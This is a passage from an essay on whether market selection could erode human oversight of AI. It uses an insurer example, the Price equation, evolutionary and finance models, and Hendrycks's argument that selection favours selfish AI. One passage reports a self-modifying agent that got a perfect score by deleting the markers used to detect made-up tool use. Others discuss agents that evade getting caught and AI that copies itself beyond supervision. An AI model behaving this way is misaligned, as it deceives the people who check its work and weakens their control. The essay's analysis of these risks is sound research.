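Copying can lead to the same bad result. When only A delegates, B earns 2 and sees A earn 4. If B copies A, its earnings fall to 1. A board that worked out its own best reply would not delegate here, so experimenters can use this case to tell copying from reasoning in laboratory markets. But deliberate choice also leads to delegation if the board aims to beat its rival, for instance because executives' bonuses depend on their firm's rank.

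### Selection on what firms want

Selection can also act on firms' aims. In models of indirect evolution, each firm chooses its best reply given its aims, and aims that earn more profit become more common. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, apply a similar idea to beliefs. In their model, many firms meet in pairs, each with a conjecture about how its rival will react, and the more profitable conjectures spread.

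Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, compare the evolution of aims with an owner's deliberate choice of an agent's incentives. In their market, two sellers offer the same good, the price is 1 minus total sales, and a parameter c measures how steeply costs rise with output. A seller may value each unit sold at β on top of the profit it brings, and each seller can see the other's β. The evolutionarily stable value, from which no small group of sellers could profitably deviate, is

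β = 1/(5 + 5c + c²).

This is always above zero, so sellers who care only about profit don't prevail. With c = 1, each seller ends up selling 9% more than it would if both maximised profit, and earning about 7% less before fixed costs. An eager seller gains for the same reason as an insurer whose manager has a visible sales bonus.

In Dufwenberg and Güth's model of delegation, two owners hire agents, yet sales and profits are the same as if they had hired nobody. The agents receive a payment per unit sold and bear the production costs. Since an agent's pay doesn't depend on what the rival sells, an owner who sets the payment is in effect setting a quantity.

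Dufwenberg and Güth present this as a difference between evolution and strategic choice, and argue that it also holds for contracts that include a share of revenue. But the form of the contract matters, as the storm insurers show. If the cost per unit doesn't rise with output, the evolved β is a fifth of the gap between that cost and the highest possible price. For those insurers the gap is £60, so β is £12 per policy. Fershtman and Judd's managers, who count only 40% of the £20 cost, also treat each policy as worth £12 more than it is. Evolution and deliberate design therefore both lead each insurer to sell 24,000 policies.

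The two approaches also agree when aims and contracts are secret, because sellers in both models then behave like ordinary profit maximisers. In the published version, *Indirect evolution vs. strategic delegation*, Dufwenberg and Güth (1999) put more weight on what the approaches share, including that both allow certain kinds of commitment.

Selection on relative profit goes further than either. If each storm insurer sells the number of policies that maximises its profit lead over the other, it sells 30,000 regardless of what its rival does, and the price falls to cost.

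| What determines sales | Policies per insurer | Price | Profit per insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners maximise profit | 20,000 | £40 | £400,000 |
| Owners choose visible bonus schemes, or visible aims evolve | 24,000 | £32 | £288,000 |
| Relative profit, with two insurers | 30,000 | £20 | £0 |

If AI agents put more weight on growth than their owners did, and rivals could see this, they might spread even if no owner chose them for that reason. Like the strategic case for removing an executive's veto, this is an inference from models of human sellers. It also requires owners to leave the agents' aims unchanged long enough for selection to act.

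### Selection between groups

Competition between groups can favour a practice even as it becomes less common within every group. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to organisations that use AI. The equation splits the change in an average trait into a part due to selection between groups and a part due to selection within them.

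For example, suppose the original insurers' game is played in two countries with industries of equal size, and insurers compete only at home. In one country, 90% of the industry keeps sign-off and the average growth rate is 2.9. In the other, 10% keeps it and the average is 2.1. Within each country, sign-off's share, x, falls at a rate of x(1 − x), or 0.09 per unit of time. But the first country's industry grows faster, which adds 0.16 per unit of time to sign-off's share of the two industries combined. The combined share therefore rises at a rate of 0.07, even though sign-off's share falls in both countries.

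Delegators keep spreading within the first country until it has no advantage left. Selection between groups can therefore protect sign-off permanently only if something keeps the groups different.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models creative work in which people can work without AI, use it as a complement by taking suggestions while producing the work themselves, or use it as a substitute that produces most of the output. Using AI as a substitute is closest to delegation, although the model has no step at which a person approves or rejects a decision.

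In each generation, people try to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short of that person, and a few do better. AI improves the typical person's result but also makes results more alike, and both effects are stronger when people use it as a substitute than as a complement. In one comparison, using AI as a complement cuts the average learning error by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by 50%.

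An individual's expected skill depends mostly on the average error, but a group advances through its best performers, whose skill depends on the spread. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and that without AI the error is 5 and the spread is 1 (invented values). Under the model's probability distribution, the average complement user ends up 3.5 points below the leader they learned from, and the average substitute user only 2.2 points below. But the best of 1,000 complement users is expected to surpass that leader by 3.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the best of 1,000 substitute users. The next generation then learns from the new leader.

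Zhong and colleagues estimate the payoffs by simulation and put them into replicator dynamics. Both kinds of AI use, complement and substitute, spread at the expense of working without AI. Substitute use also invades a population of complement users and is the only strategy that survives. In separate simulations, populations that began with 10% complement users had lower median skill at first than those that began with 10% substitute users, but overtook them after 18 generations.

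Complement use can win out over substitute use when people interact mostly within their own group. Zhong and colleagues divide 1,000 people into three groups. One starts without AI, and the other two start with a few early adopters each, complement users in one and substitute users in the other. In a run where 85% of encounters take place within groups, complement use spreads to all three, whereas substitute use takes over when people mix freely. The settings reported for this run reduce the learning error equally for both kinds of use, which contradicts the model's premise and may be a misprint. In a more informative set of 100 runs with different settings, complement use prevails only when more than about 90% of encounters are within groups.

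Despite the paper's title, no group in the model dies out or takes over another. The mechanism is imitation, in which people copy more skilled people, mostly inside their own group and occasionally outside it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation and that AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety.

They recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and diversity among AI models. For insurers, the nearest equivalent might be national markets that exclude foreign firms which delegate. The boundary has to slow the spread of delegation until the benefits of restraint appear, and these benefits have to be large enough for outsiders to notice. If countries never observed each other's results, oversight might survive in one country, but no other country would copy it.

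## How fast selection can remove human oversight

The Price equation, used earlier to split the change in sign-off into a part between two countries and a part within them, can also be applied to the firms within a country. There it separates the movement of business between insurers from changes in each insurer's own practice.

### Deriving the Price equation

Each insurer i has a share qᵢ of the industry's business and a number zᵢ, which is 1 if it keeps human oversight and 0 if it delegates. The share of business under oversight is then the weighted average z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ.

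Over a year, insurer i's business grows by a factor wᵢ, its fitness, and the whole industry grows by w̄, the weighted average of these factors. The insurer's share therefore changes from qᵢ to qᵢwᵢ/w̄. Its practice may change too, by Δzᵢ, which is −1 if it drops oversight, +1 if it restores it and 0 otherwise. The new average is Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average leaves

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ + Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)Δzᵢ.

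Because wᵢ/w̄ averages 1, the first sum is a covariance. The second is a weighted average, which statisticians write as E, so the equation becomes

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)Δz].

The covariance measures selection between firms. It is zero if insurers with and without oversight grow equally fast, however many boards change their minds about oversight. The second term measures change within firms, and it is zero if every insurer keeps its practice. Some of that change may be deliberate choice and some imitation, which the equation does not separate. The equation covers only firms that existed at the start of the year, so new entrants need a separate term.

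### One year in an industry that mostly keeps oversight

If insurers with human oversight hold 90% of the business and neither grow nor shrink, while those that delegate to AI grow 5% a year, the industry grows 0.5% in the first year. Selection alone then lowers the share under oversight by less than half a percentage point, from 90% to about 89.6% (0.9/1.005).

If a tenth of the overseeing insurers, measured by business, also drop oversight at the end of the same year, the share falls by another 9 percentage points, to 80.6%. That drop is twenty times as large as the one caused by selection.

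The factor of twenty applies only at this early stage. Let x be the share under oversight, s the growth gap (the yearly growth advantage of delegators) and a the fraction of overseeing firms that give up oversight in a year. The deliberate-choice term is a/(s(1 − x)) times the selection term. With s and a unchanged, this ratio is only 2.2 once oversight is down to 10%. If the growth gap is 50% instead, selection becomes the larger term as soon as oversight falls below 80%. A researcher who studied only the first few years could wrongly conclude that selection hardly matters.

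Boards can also reverse delegation. If about 4% of delegating insurers brought back their adjusters in the first year of the example, they would cancel the effect of selection that year.

### From 90% to 10%

Under selection alone, the odds of oversight, x/(1 − x), shrink at the rate s. When oversight falls from 90% to 10%, the odds go from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the time this takes is

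t = 4.39/s.

If growth is continuous, that is 88 years with s = 0.05 and 9 years with s = 0.5. If the 5% and 50% compound once a year, the times are 90 and 11 years.

For other starting and finishing shares, t is the logarithm of the ratio of the finishing odds to the starting odds, divided by s. The starting share affects t considerably when delegators are rare.

| Growth gap s | Oversight falls from 90% to 10% | Oversight falls from 99.9% to 10% |
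|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88 years | 182 years |
| 0.1 | 44 years | 91 years |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 18 years |

The 88-year figure shows that a modest cost advantage can't remove oversight within a decade just by moving customers between insurers. That would take a gap of about 0.44, sustained for all ten years. The figure is not a forecast, since both AI and the insurance business will change well before 88 years have passed.

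The larger the gap, the faster selection works, and the more likely firms are to choose to drop oversight before selection eliminates them. In an industry of constant size with s = 0.5, insurers with oversight lose business at only 5% a year at first, but at 45% a year by the end. Their boards would have several years of mounting losses in which to reconsider, and many would presumably drop their adjusters before their firms failed.

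Even slow adoption of delegation removes oversight faster than weak selection does. If a tenth of the remaining overseeing insurers give up oversight each year, their market share falls from 90% to 10% in 21 years with no growth gap, or in 16 years with a 5% gap. Entry can also speed the decline. If new insurers that delegate from their first day took 5% of every incumbent's business each year, the same fall would take about 43 years without any incumbent changing its practice. Firm data are needed to measure how much business actually moves between firms.

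The formula also leaves out luck, which matters most when only one or two firms delegate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, cites a result from genetics that a new gene giving its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, because it will probably die out while it is still rare. The first insurer to delegate could likewise fail for reasons unrelated to delegation.

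### Why differences in growth set the limit

The covariance between z and relative growth can't be larger in size than the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of z is √(x(1 − x)), which is never more than 1/2, so in one year selection can't shift the share under oversight by more than half the standard deviation of relative growth. If that standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the share can fall by at most 2 points a year, and it falls that much only if the industry is evenly split and oversight accounts for all the differences in growth.

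In practice, insurers also grow at different rates because of their brands, their managers and the weather. These causes raise the upper limit on how fast selection can remove human oversight, but they speed up its actual decline only if they are correlated with delegation.

Yudkowsky stresses that selection depends on the covariance between a trait and growth, not on their correlation. A trait that ranges from 0 to 9 could predict almost perfectly a growth rate that ranges from 50.0001 to 50.0009, and selection would still barely act on it. So a study finding that delegation predicts growth very well would not show how fast oversight was disappearing. Estimating that speed requires the size of the difference in growth between firms that delegate and firms that keep human oversight.

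Yudkowsky points out that a gene that saves its whole species from extinction doesn't become more common, because selection depends only on growth relative to the average. Similarly, selection wouldn't reward an insurer whose adjusters caught an error that would have discredited the entire industry.

### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

Lo and Zhao, in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, measure how much faster a population adapts when its members can also improve themselves. Each individual in their model chooses action A with probability f and action B otherwise. In each generation, only one action succeeds, the same one for everyone, and only individuals who chose it have offspring.

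If A succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A lineage that always picked the likelier action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. For any other f, the lineage loses expected logarithmic growth of

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret.

Lo and Zhao then abruptly raise p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way the new conditions reward, while the others still choose A 40% of the time. They compare three ways of adapting, all of which involve selection.

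- Under selection alone, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' sizes change.
- Under inherited learning, the badly adapted lineage closes 10% of its remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on.
- Under directed search, that lineage first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a half. An outside evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as before.

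In the baseline, the searching lineage generates only one variant per generation. The table gives averages over 200,000 simulated histories.

| Generations until growth regret falls to | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its initial level | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Most of the time selection takes passes before the well-adapted lineage becomes common. Its growth advantage is 0.081 per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty", and it grows with the logarithm of the starting rarity. The displacement formula used for the insurers gives 141 generations for the lineage to reach 90%, which corresponds to about 1% of the initial regret, compared with 145 in the simulation.

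Inherited learning is faster in the long run than selection alone only if λ, the fraction of the gap it closes per generation, exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the well-adapted lineage's initial growth advantage. Here the threshold is 7.8%, slightly below the baseline λ of 10%. With λ at 1%, the population takes 223 generations to reach the 1% level, longer than under selection alone.

Adding some learning to selection can slow adaptation, because the badly adapted majority improves just enough to keep its place. As its behaviour gets closer to the optimum, the better-adapted lineage's growth advantage shrinks, and that lineage never becomes more than a small minority. Similarly, cautious insurers that trimmed their reviews a little each year without abolishing them could narrow the growth gap with less cautious firms and delay their own replacement.

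A generation here is a cycle of AI improvement, so 145 generations does not mean 145 years of protection. Lo and Zhao also assume that learning and search always move toward the right behaviour. When they instead give the evaluator a wrong target, the searching lineage reaches the wrong behaviour as quickly as it would have reached the right one.

Selection then has to correct the mistake, which can take a very long time. If an evaluator's target is 0.65 when the best behaviour is 0.60, the few individuals who behave correctly have an advantage of only about 0.005 per generation, and need roughly 1,700 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. Insurers would be in a similar position if their boards judged delegation by the salaries it saved and ignored the later court claims. Almost all of them might delegate within a few years, and the few that kept their adjusters would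 regain the market very slowly.

### Hendrycks's three conditions

This arithmetic assumes that competitors keep their traits long enough for differences in growth to add up. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the paper that prompted Cowen's complaint on Marginal Revolution, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will do so. He adopts the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates.

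Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet these conditions. Different users want different systems. Developers build new versions from old ones, and even a system trained from scratch reuses successful designs and data. The Price equation requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not exact copying. Generations could eventually last minutes, so many rounds of selection could occur within a human lifetime.

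Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish AI, meaning systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so it will tend to do worse. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers will build more competitive agents.

Hendrycks describes people who check an AI system's output carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct, which is a decision based on experience. He describes selection when he writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted", and imitation when he predicts that corporations with less capable designs will copy better ones.

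Hendrycks presents web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, in which Google's Chrome spread while Microsoft's Internet Explorer died out. But Microsoft survived and switched to Edge, a new browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. This was selection among browsers, but a Price equation for firms would put Microsoft's switch in the second term, which measures change within firms. Strong selection among AI systems can therefore occur with very little selection among the firms that use them.

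### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Following Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are passed on and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires and human societies are marginal cases because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Firms seem to be marginal cases too.

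Companies also borrow from competitors, so a product can descend from many earlier products at several firms. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection is weaker when lineages mix in this way. Among the insurers, a firm that has fallen behind can adopt a competitor's successful practice instead of shrinking.

Their main objection is that people do the selecting. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made most of them meek by rarely letting aggressive dogs reproduce. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so they can select for obedience. Market competition needn't prevent this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous and regulators set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed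 to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early fears that competition would erode its standards.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from both industries. It has far more uses, which makes its failures harder to list in advance, and its engineers understand it less well. They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could well make AI systems dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) writes that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before, while Friederich worries about them less but still fears other routes to disaster.

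This is a good reply to the claim that competition automatically breeds selfish machines. It is less reassuring about oversight, because breeding produces whatever traits the breeder selects for. If customers choose the cheapest policy and the fastest payment, they favour insurers without adjusters, even if the AI systems involved are perfectly obedient. The aviation example applies only where customers or regulators can see the danger. A plane crash makes the news the same day, but a wrongly refused claim may take years to reach a court. Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation, which is a political pressure as much as a commercial one.

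Human control of AI reproduction is less complete than it was when Boudry and Friederich noted that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system whose agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant got a perfect score by deleting the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use. People still ran the experiment, so the system had not escaped human control, but selecting for high scores had favored behavior they did not want.

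### Why corporations copy themselves badly

Yudkowsky goes further and denies that corporations evolve in any strong sense. They compete, have limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off doesn't much resemble its parent, because a corporation's character depends heavily on its senior people and a chief executive can't be copied into the new company. If a trait fades after four generations, selection can accumulate over only four generations. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread.

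Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, which Yudkowsky compares to the absence of short-lived stars from the night sky. The surviving stars' features become more common, but new stars don't inherit them. In his view, humans design the complex features of corporations, and bankruptcy only filters the results.

Imperfect transmission of practices can stop selection well short of removing oversight completely. With the same 5% growth gap, if 5% of firms switch practice at random each year, in both directions, oversight settles at 38% of the industry, where switching balances selection. If only one firm in a thousand switches each year, oversight settles at 2%.

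However, Yudkowsky's argument is about the evolution of complex adaptations, and giving up sign-off is a simple change. A reader commenting on his post gave the example of nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disables the circuit would be enough to start runaway growth. Dropping adjusters is similar, since a firm only has to remove something.

The insurer does not have to reproduce. It only has to stay in business and keep operating without adjusters, which is easier than operating with them. Oversight requires continual hiring, training and time, so a firm can lose it through neglect, but hardly any firm will regain it that way. It is therefore too generous to assume that firms switch randomly in both directions. If firms forget practices, oversight is among those they are most likely to forget, so poor transmission would speed up its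 decline.

### Firms that can copy their staff

Yudkowsky's objection depends on firms being made of people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, considers firms in which AI systems do all the work, including management. Such a firm could copy its best engineer, a team that works well together, or the chief executive. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporation of fifty years ago hasn't cloned itself and replaced all the others, and answers that corporations consist of people, who are not easy to copy. An automated firm would not have this problem, so Patel expects it to evolve in ways that human firms cannot. He is only 25% confident in the picture as a whole.

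If he is right, transmission would improve and the growth gap would probably widen. An insurer with human sign-off could copy everything except its adjusters, so the time needed to train them would limit its growth. If it can expand by 10% a year while an automated rival expands by 60%, the share of the market under human oversight would fall from 90% to 10% in about 12 years, provided the rival finds customers that quickly.

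Patel also expects a firm's advantage to lie in data and trained models that competitors can't legally take. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, he notes, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model without stealing it. If he is right, this would weaken Boudry and Friederich's point about borrowing between companies. A company that can't copy the leader has to build its own version or lose business, so more of the change would come from selection.

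The argument does not explain why the first fully automated firm gave up human oversight. Faithful copying helps to explain how such firms could displace the others, but only once they have removed their human decision makers. Copying may also happen mostly inside firms. Patel considers it possible but not inevitable that a company able to replicate any team would absorb the whole economy, since a very large firm might lose touch with what customers want. If one firm did absorb the rest, no competitor would be left to take its business, so the covariance term would be zero and any further change in oversight would have to come from inside that firm.

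## Do markets eliminate poor decision makers? Theory from finance

The displacement formula takes the growth gap as given, but the gap depends on what a firm earns, how much of that it reinvests and how often it suffers a large loss. Economists have worked out how these interact for investors, whose growth is easy to define as the change in their wealth after each bet. Richer investors also have more influence on prices. According to the market selection hypothesis, investors who judge badly lose their money to investors who judge well, until only those with good judgement remain.

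### Friedman's "as if" defence

The hypothesis began as an argument about firms. Critics of standard economic theory objected that managers lack the information to maximise profits. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that economists can still treat the firms that survive as if they maximised profits. A firm may act from habit or by chance, but if its behaviour happens to maximise returns, it will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will lose resources and need outside money to stay open. Friedman compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each one were seeking the most sunlight.

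This claim goes further than Alchian's. He remarked that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Likewise, if every insurer handles claims badly, selection can favour only those that handle them least badly.

In the 1960s, the economists Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the argument to share prices. Cootner reasoned that better forecasters would grow richer, so their forecasts would carry more weight and pull prices towards true values.

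### How a higher average return can ruin an investor

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann challenged this view in two papers. In their 1990 model, "noise traders" with mistaken beliefs take on more risk than accurate investors and earn a higher average return. But Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that the model fixes the number of noise traders in advance, so it can't show whether they would survive.

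A high average return doesn't guarantee survival either. In a simplified version of Blume and Easley's coin-tossing example, investors divide all their wealth between heads and tails in each round, and the money they put on the winning side doubles. The coin lands heads 60% of the time. An accurate investor puts 60% on heads, while an overconfident one, who thinks the chance of heads is 90%, puts 90% on it.

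| | Accurate investor | Overconfident investor |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after heads | × 1.2 | × 1.8 |
| Wealth after tails | × 0.8 | × 0.2 |
| Average return per round | +4% | +16% |
| Long-run growth per round | +2% | −25% |

The overconfident investor has four times the average return and still goes broke, because each loss takes nearly three wins to repair.

De Long and his co-authors argued in 1991 that noise traders might survive as a group, because the wealth of a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. If each overconfident investor bets on 100 tosses of a separate coin, their wealth should grow more than a millionfold on average. But this average depends on people who win about 93 of their 100 tosses, and fewer than one in ten trillion would. Blume and Easley conclude that in any group of finite size, the noise traders' share of wealth eventually disappears. They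 also object that the 1991 model takes prices as given. If noise traders came to dominate a market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate investors could profit from those mistakes.

Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but it may take a long time to arrive. After ten tosses, a thousand overconfident investors would together hold about three times as much as a thousand accurate ones. About 46 of the overconfident investors would have won at least nine tosses, and they would hold most of the group's wealth. Firms that watched their reckless competitors for ten years could easily conclude that recklessness is profitable.

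### The survival index

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, work out who survives when investors trade with each other and prices adjust. Their main result needs several assumptions:

- markets are complete, which means that investors can bet on every possible event;
- the economy's total income stays between fixed limits;
- investors live forever and maximise their discounted expected utility, given their own beliefs;
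- extra consumption becomes extremely valuable to anyone who has almost none;
- nobody rules out an event that can happen.

Suppose also that the chances are the same every year, whatever happened before. Each investor i then has a survival index

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ p log(p/qᵢ).

Here βᵢ is the investor's discount factor, p is an event's true probability, qᵢ is the probability the investor assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible events. The sum is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the investor's beliefs, which is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. It has the same form as Lo and Zhao's growth regret. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing.

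Among equally patient investors, accurate ones drive out the others. Sandroni showed this in 2000 for an economy whose income comes from a fixed set of assets.

Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index, but they did matter in 1992, when Blume and Easley studied investors who follow arbitrary rules for saving and betting. They found that the rule with the fastest expected growth in wealth share wins, so an investor with correct beliefs and consistent preferences could lose to someone whose wealth share happened to grow faster under an irrational rule. In the 2006 model, investors also choose how much to save, and attitudes to risk no longer affect who wins.

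### A patient investor with worse beliefs

Suppose two investors with equal wealth bet each year on whether there will be a severe storm, which has a true chance of 50%.

| | Accurate investor | Patient investor |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a storm | 50% | 60% |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Log of discount factor | −0.051 | −0.020 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.020 |
| Survival index | −0.051 | −0.041 |

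If both have logarithmic utility, the accurate investor spends 5% of his wealth each year and the patient one spends 2%. Relative to him, the patient investor loses about 2% a year through bad bets but gains about 3% by spending less, so in the long run she owns nearly all the wealth. To survive despite her bad bets, she would need a discount factor of at least 0.97. As her share grows, the market's estimate of the chance of a storm drifts from about 55% to 60%, further from the truth.

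The difference between the two indices serves as the growth gap s in the displacement formula. Here it is only 0.011 a year, so her share of the wealth takes about 206 years to rise from 50% to 90%.

If the two investors were equally patient, and one believed the chance was 40% while the other believed it was 60%, their indices would tie. Neither would vanish, and each would at some point hold nearly all the wealth. Someone looking at the market at such a moment would see a clear winner, even though neither investor was better than the other.

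Investors who learn the true probabilities don't necessarily survive in the market. If two investors both learn by Bayes' rule, the one with more parameters to estimate learns slightly more slowly. In Blume and Easley's survey, one extra parameter shrinks an investor's relative wealth roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, her relative wealth would be on the order of a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been.

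*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares Bayesian investors with "no-regret" learning algorithms, whose average shortfall per round against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. These algorithms aren't guaranteed to survive in the market, because relative wealth depends on the total shortfall, which can keep growing while the average falls. This is the closest that market selection theory comes to studying AI traders, but proofs and simulations can't show how AI systems trading real money would fare.

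### When nobody can take the other side

Blume and Easley's 2008 survey includes an example in which an accurate investor loses because markets are incomplete. Two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes the asset triples their money. Given their preferences, the accurate investor saves 25% of his wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5%. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half at date 1 to about 2.5% at date 10.

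The optimist is wrong every time, but his mistake makes him save more, and the accurate investor cannot bet against him. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived. In a more complicated version, they show that allowing such bets would reverse the outcome.

Insurers are in a similar position. A board may believe that rivals delegating to AI underestimate future court claims, but it probably can't buy a contract that pays out if those claims arrive. It can only keep its own adjusters and wait while its rivals expand because of their optimism.

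### Growth, survival and influence on prices

The assumption that total income stays within limits also matters. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, drop it and find that a mistaken investor can outlast an accurate one even in a complete market. An accurate investor who strongly dislikes risk holds fewer shares than would maximise the growth of their wealth, so a moderate optimist, who holds more, may come closer to the maximum.

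"Moderate" optimism can be a large error here. In one example from Kogan and colleagues, dividends grow by 12% a year on average with a volatility of 18%, and investors have a relative risk aversion of 5. An optimist who expects growth of 25% outlives the accurate investor. By their formula, optimists are ruined only if they overestimate growth by more than about 26 percentage points, while pessimists always lose. Kogan and colleagues caution that investors in this model consume only at the end, so mistaken beliefs can't harm them by changing how much they spend before then.

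Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) treat the question more generally in *Market Selection* and find that the hypothesis holds if total income or relative risk aversion is bounded, but can't be extended much further. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) adds that risk preferences can matter even when total income is bounded, provided there are very many tiny investors, because each can then grow without limit relative to their starting size.

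Kogan and colleagues also distinguish between surviving in a market and influencing its prices. In another of their examples, a pessimist starts with half the wealth in an economy that lasts 50 years. He expects dividends to shrink by 4% a year, when they tend to grow by 5%. On the most likely path, he has only 1% of the wealth after 25 years, but by their formula the share price is still about 8.5% lower than it would be without him.

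He can do this because he bets on a collapse in dividends. These bets are cheap because a collapse is unlikely, but if one happened, everyone else would badly need the money. A small change in who would receive that money therefore moves prices a lot. This mechanism doesn't transfer easily to claims handling, where an insurer with 1% of the market has little effect on premiums.

Blume and Easley also describe work by Condie (2008) on investors who judge each portfolio by the worst of several probabilities they consider plausible. If the economy's total income is certain, these investors can survive alongside accurate ones by avoiding all risk, but then they don't affect prices. If total income is risky, they generally vanish.

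### How long elimination takes

Markets can take centuries to eliminate investors with mistaken beliefs. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If everyone has the same preferences, the mistaken investors eventually vanish, but Yan calibrates the model and finds the process "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate.

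In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) find that investors with inaccurate estimates lose wealth much faster when there are many assets. In their calibration, an investor whose estimates of expected returns are off by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year.

The storm bets suggest that the number of assets strongly affects the speed of selection because more assets give people more separate chances to lose money by being wrong. If both investors have the same discount factor, the one who thinks the chance of a storm is 60% takes about 108 years to fall from half of the wealth to 10%. If she makes the same mistake about ten unrelated events each year, the fall takes about 11 years.

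### Patient owners and costly oversight

An insurer's capital grows by what it earns, minus what it pays its owners, plus what outsiders invest. As with investors, patience can make up for lower returns. Suppose an insurer with sign-off earns 10% on its capital and reinvests nine-tenths of that, so it grows by 9% a year. A delegating rival earns 14% but pays out half, so it grows by 7%. The less profitable insurer gains market share as long as its owners accept small dividends. If the rival's owners also reinvested nine-tenths, the rival would grow by 12.6% and the insurer with sign-off would lose market share, though its share would take more than a century to fall from 90% to 10%.

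Selection can also favour the less profitable firm if its rival takes more risk. Suppose the insurer with sign-off grows steadily by 7% a year. The delegator grows by 12% in most years, but has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing 60% of its capital to court judgments. Its average growth is 8.4% a year, but its long-run compound growth is only about 6.4%. Selection would therefore favour the insurer with sign-off, but so weakly that its market share would take more than 700 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The delegator has a 60% chance of avoiding such a loss in its first ten years, and other boards might copy it.

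Outside funding can keep a firm going whatever its profits, as Friedman allowed. In their 2007 article, Blume and Easley note that if markets were complete and all investors had correct expectations, nobody would fund a firm that failed to maximise profits, so it would never open. If some investors are mistaken, the firm's survival depends on how those investors fare. A wealthy owner who values human sign-off could pay for it for decades, while investors who overrate AI could keep funding unprofitable firms that delegate to it.

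Even perfect profit maximisation may not help a firm survive. Blume and Easley report a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt, because their owners withdraw all reserves above a certain level and a long enough run of losses will exhaust the rest. Firms that keep more in reserve have a chance of lasting indefinitely. In the long run, the surviving firms might therefore be those with the largest reserves, whether or not they kept human oversight.

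### Where firms differ from traders

A trader who makes a bad bet loses money directly to whoever took the other side. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may eventually lose money in court, but its competitors gain only if customers notice and leave. Selection against bad decisions should therefore be weaker among insurers than among traders.

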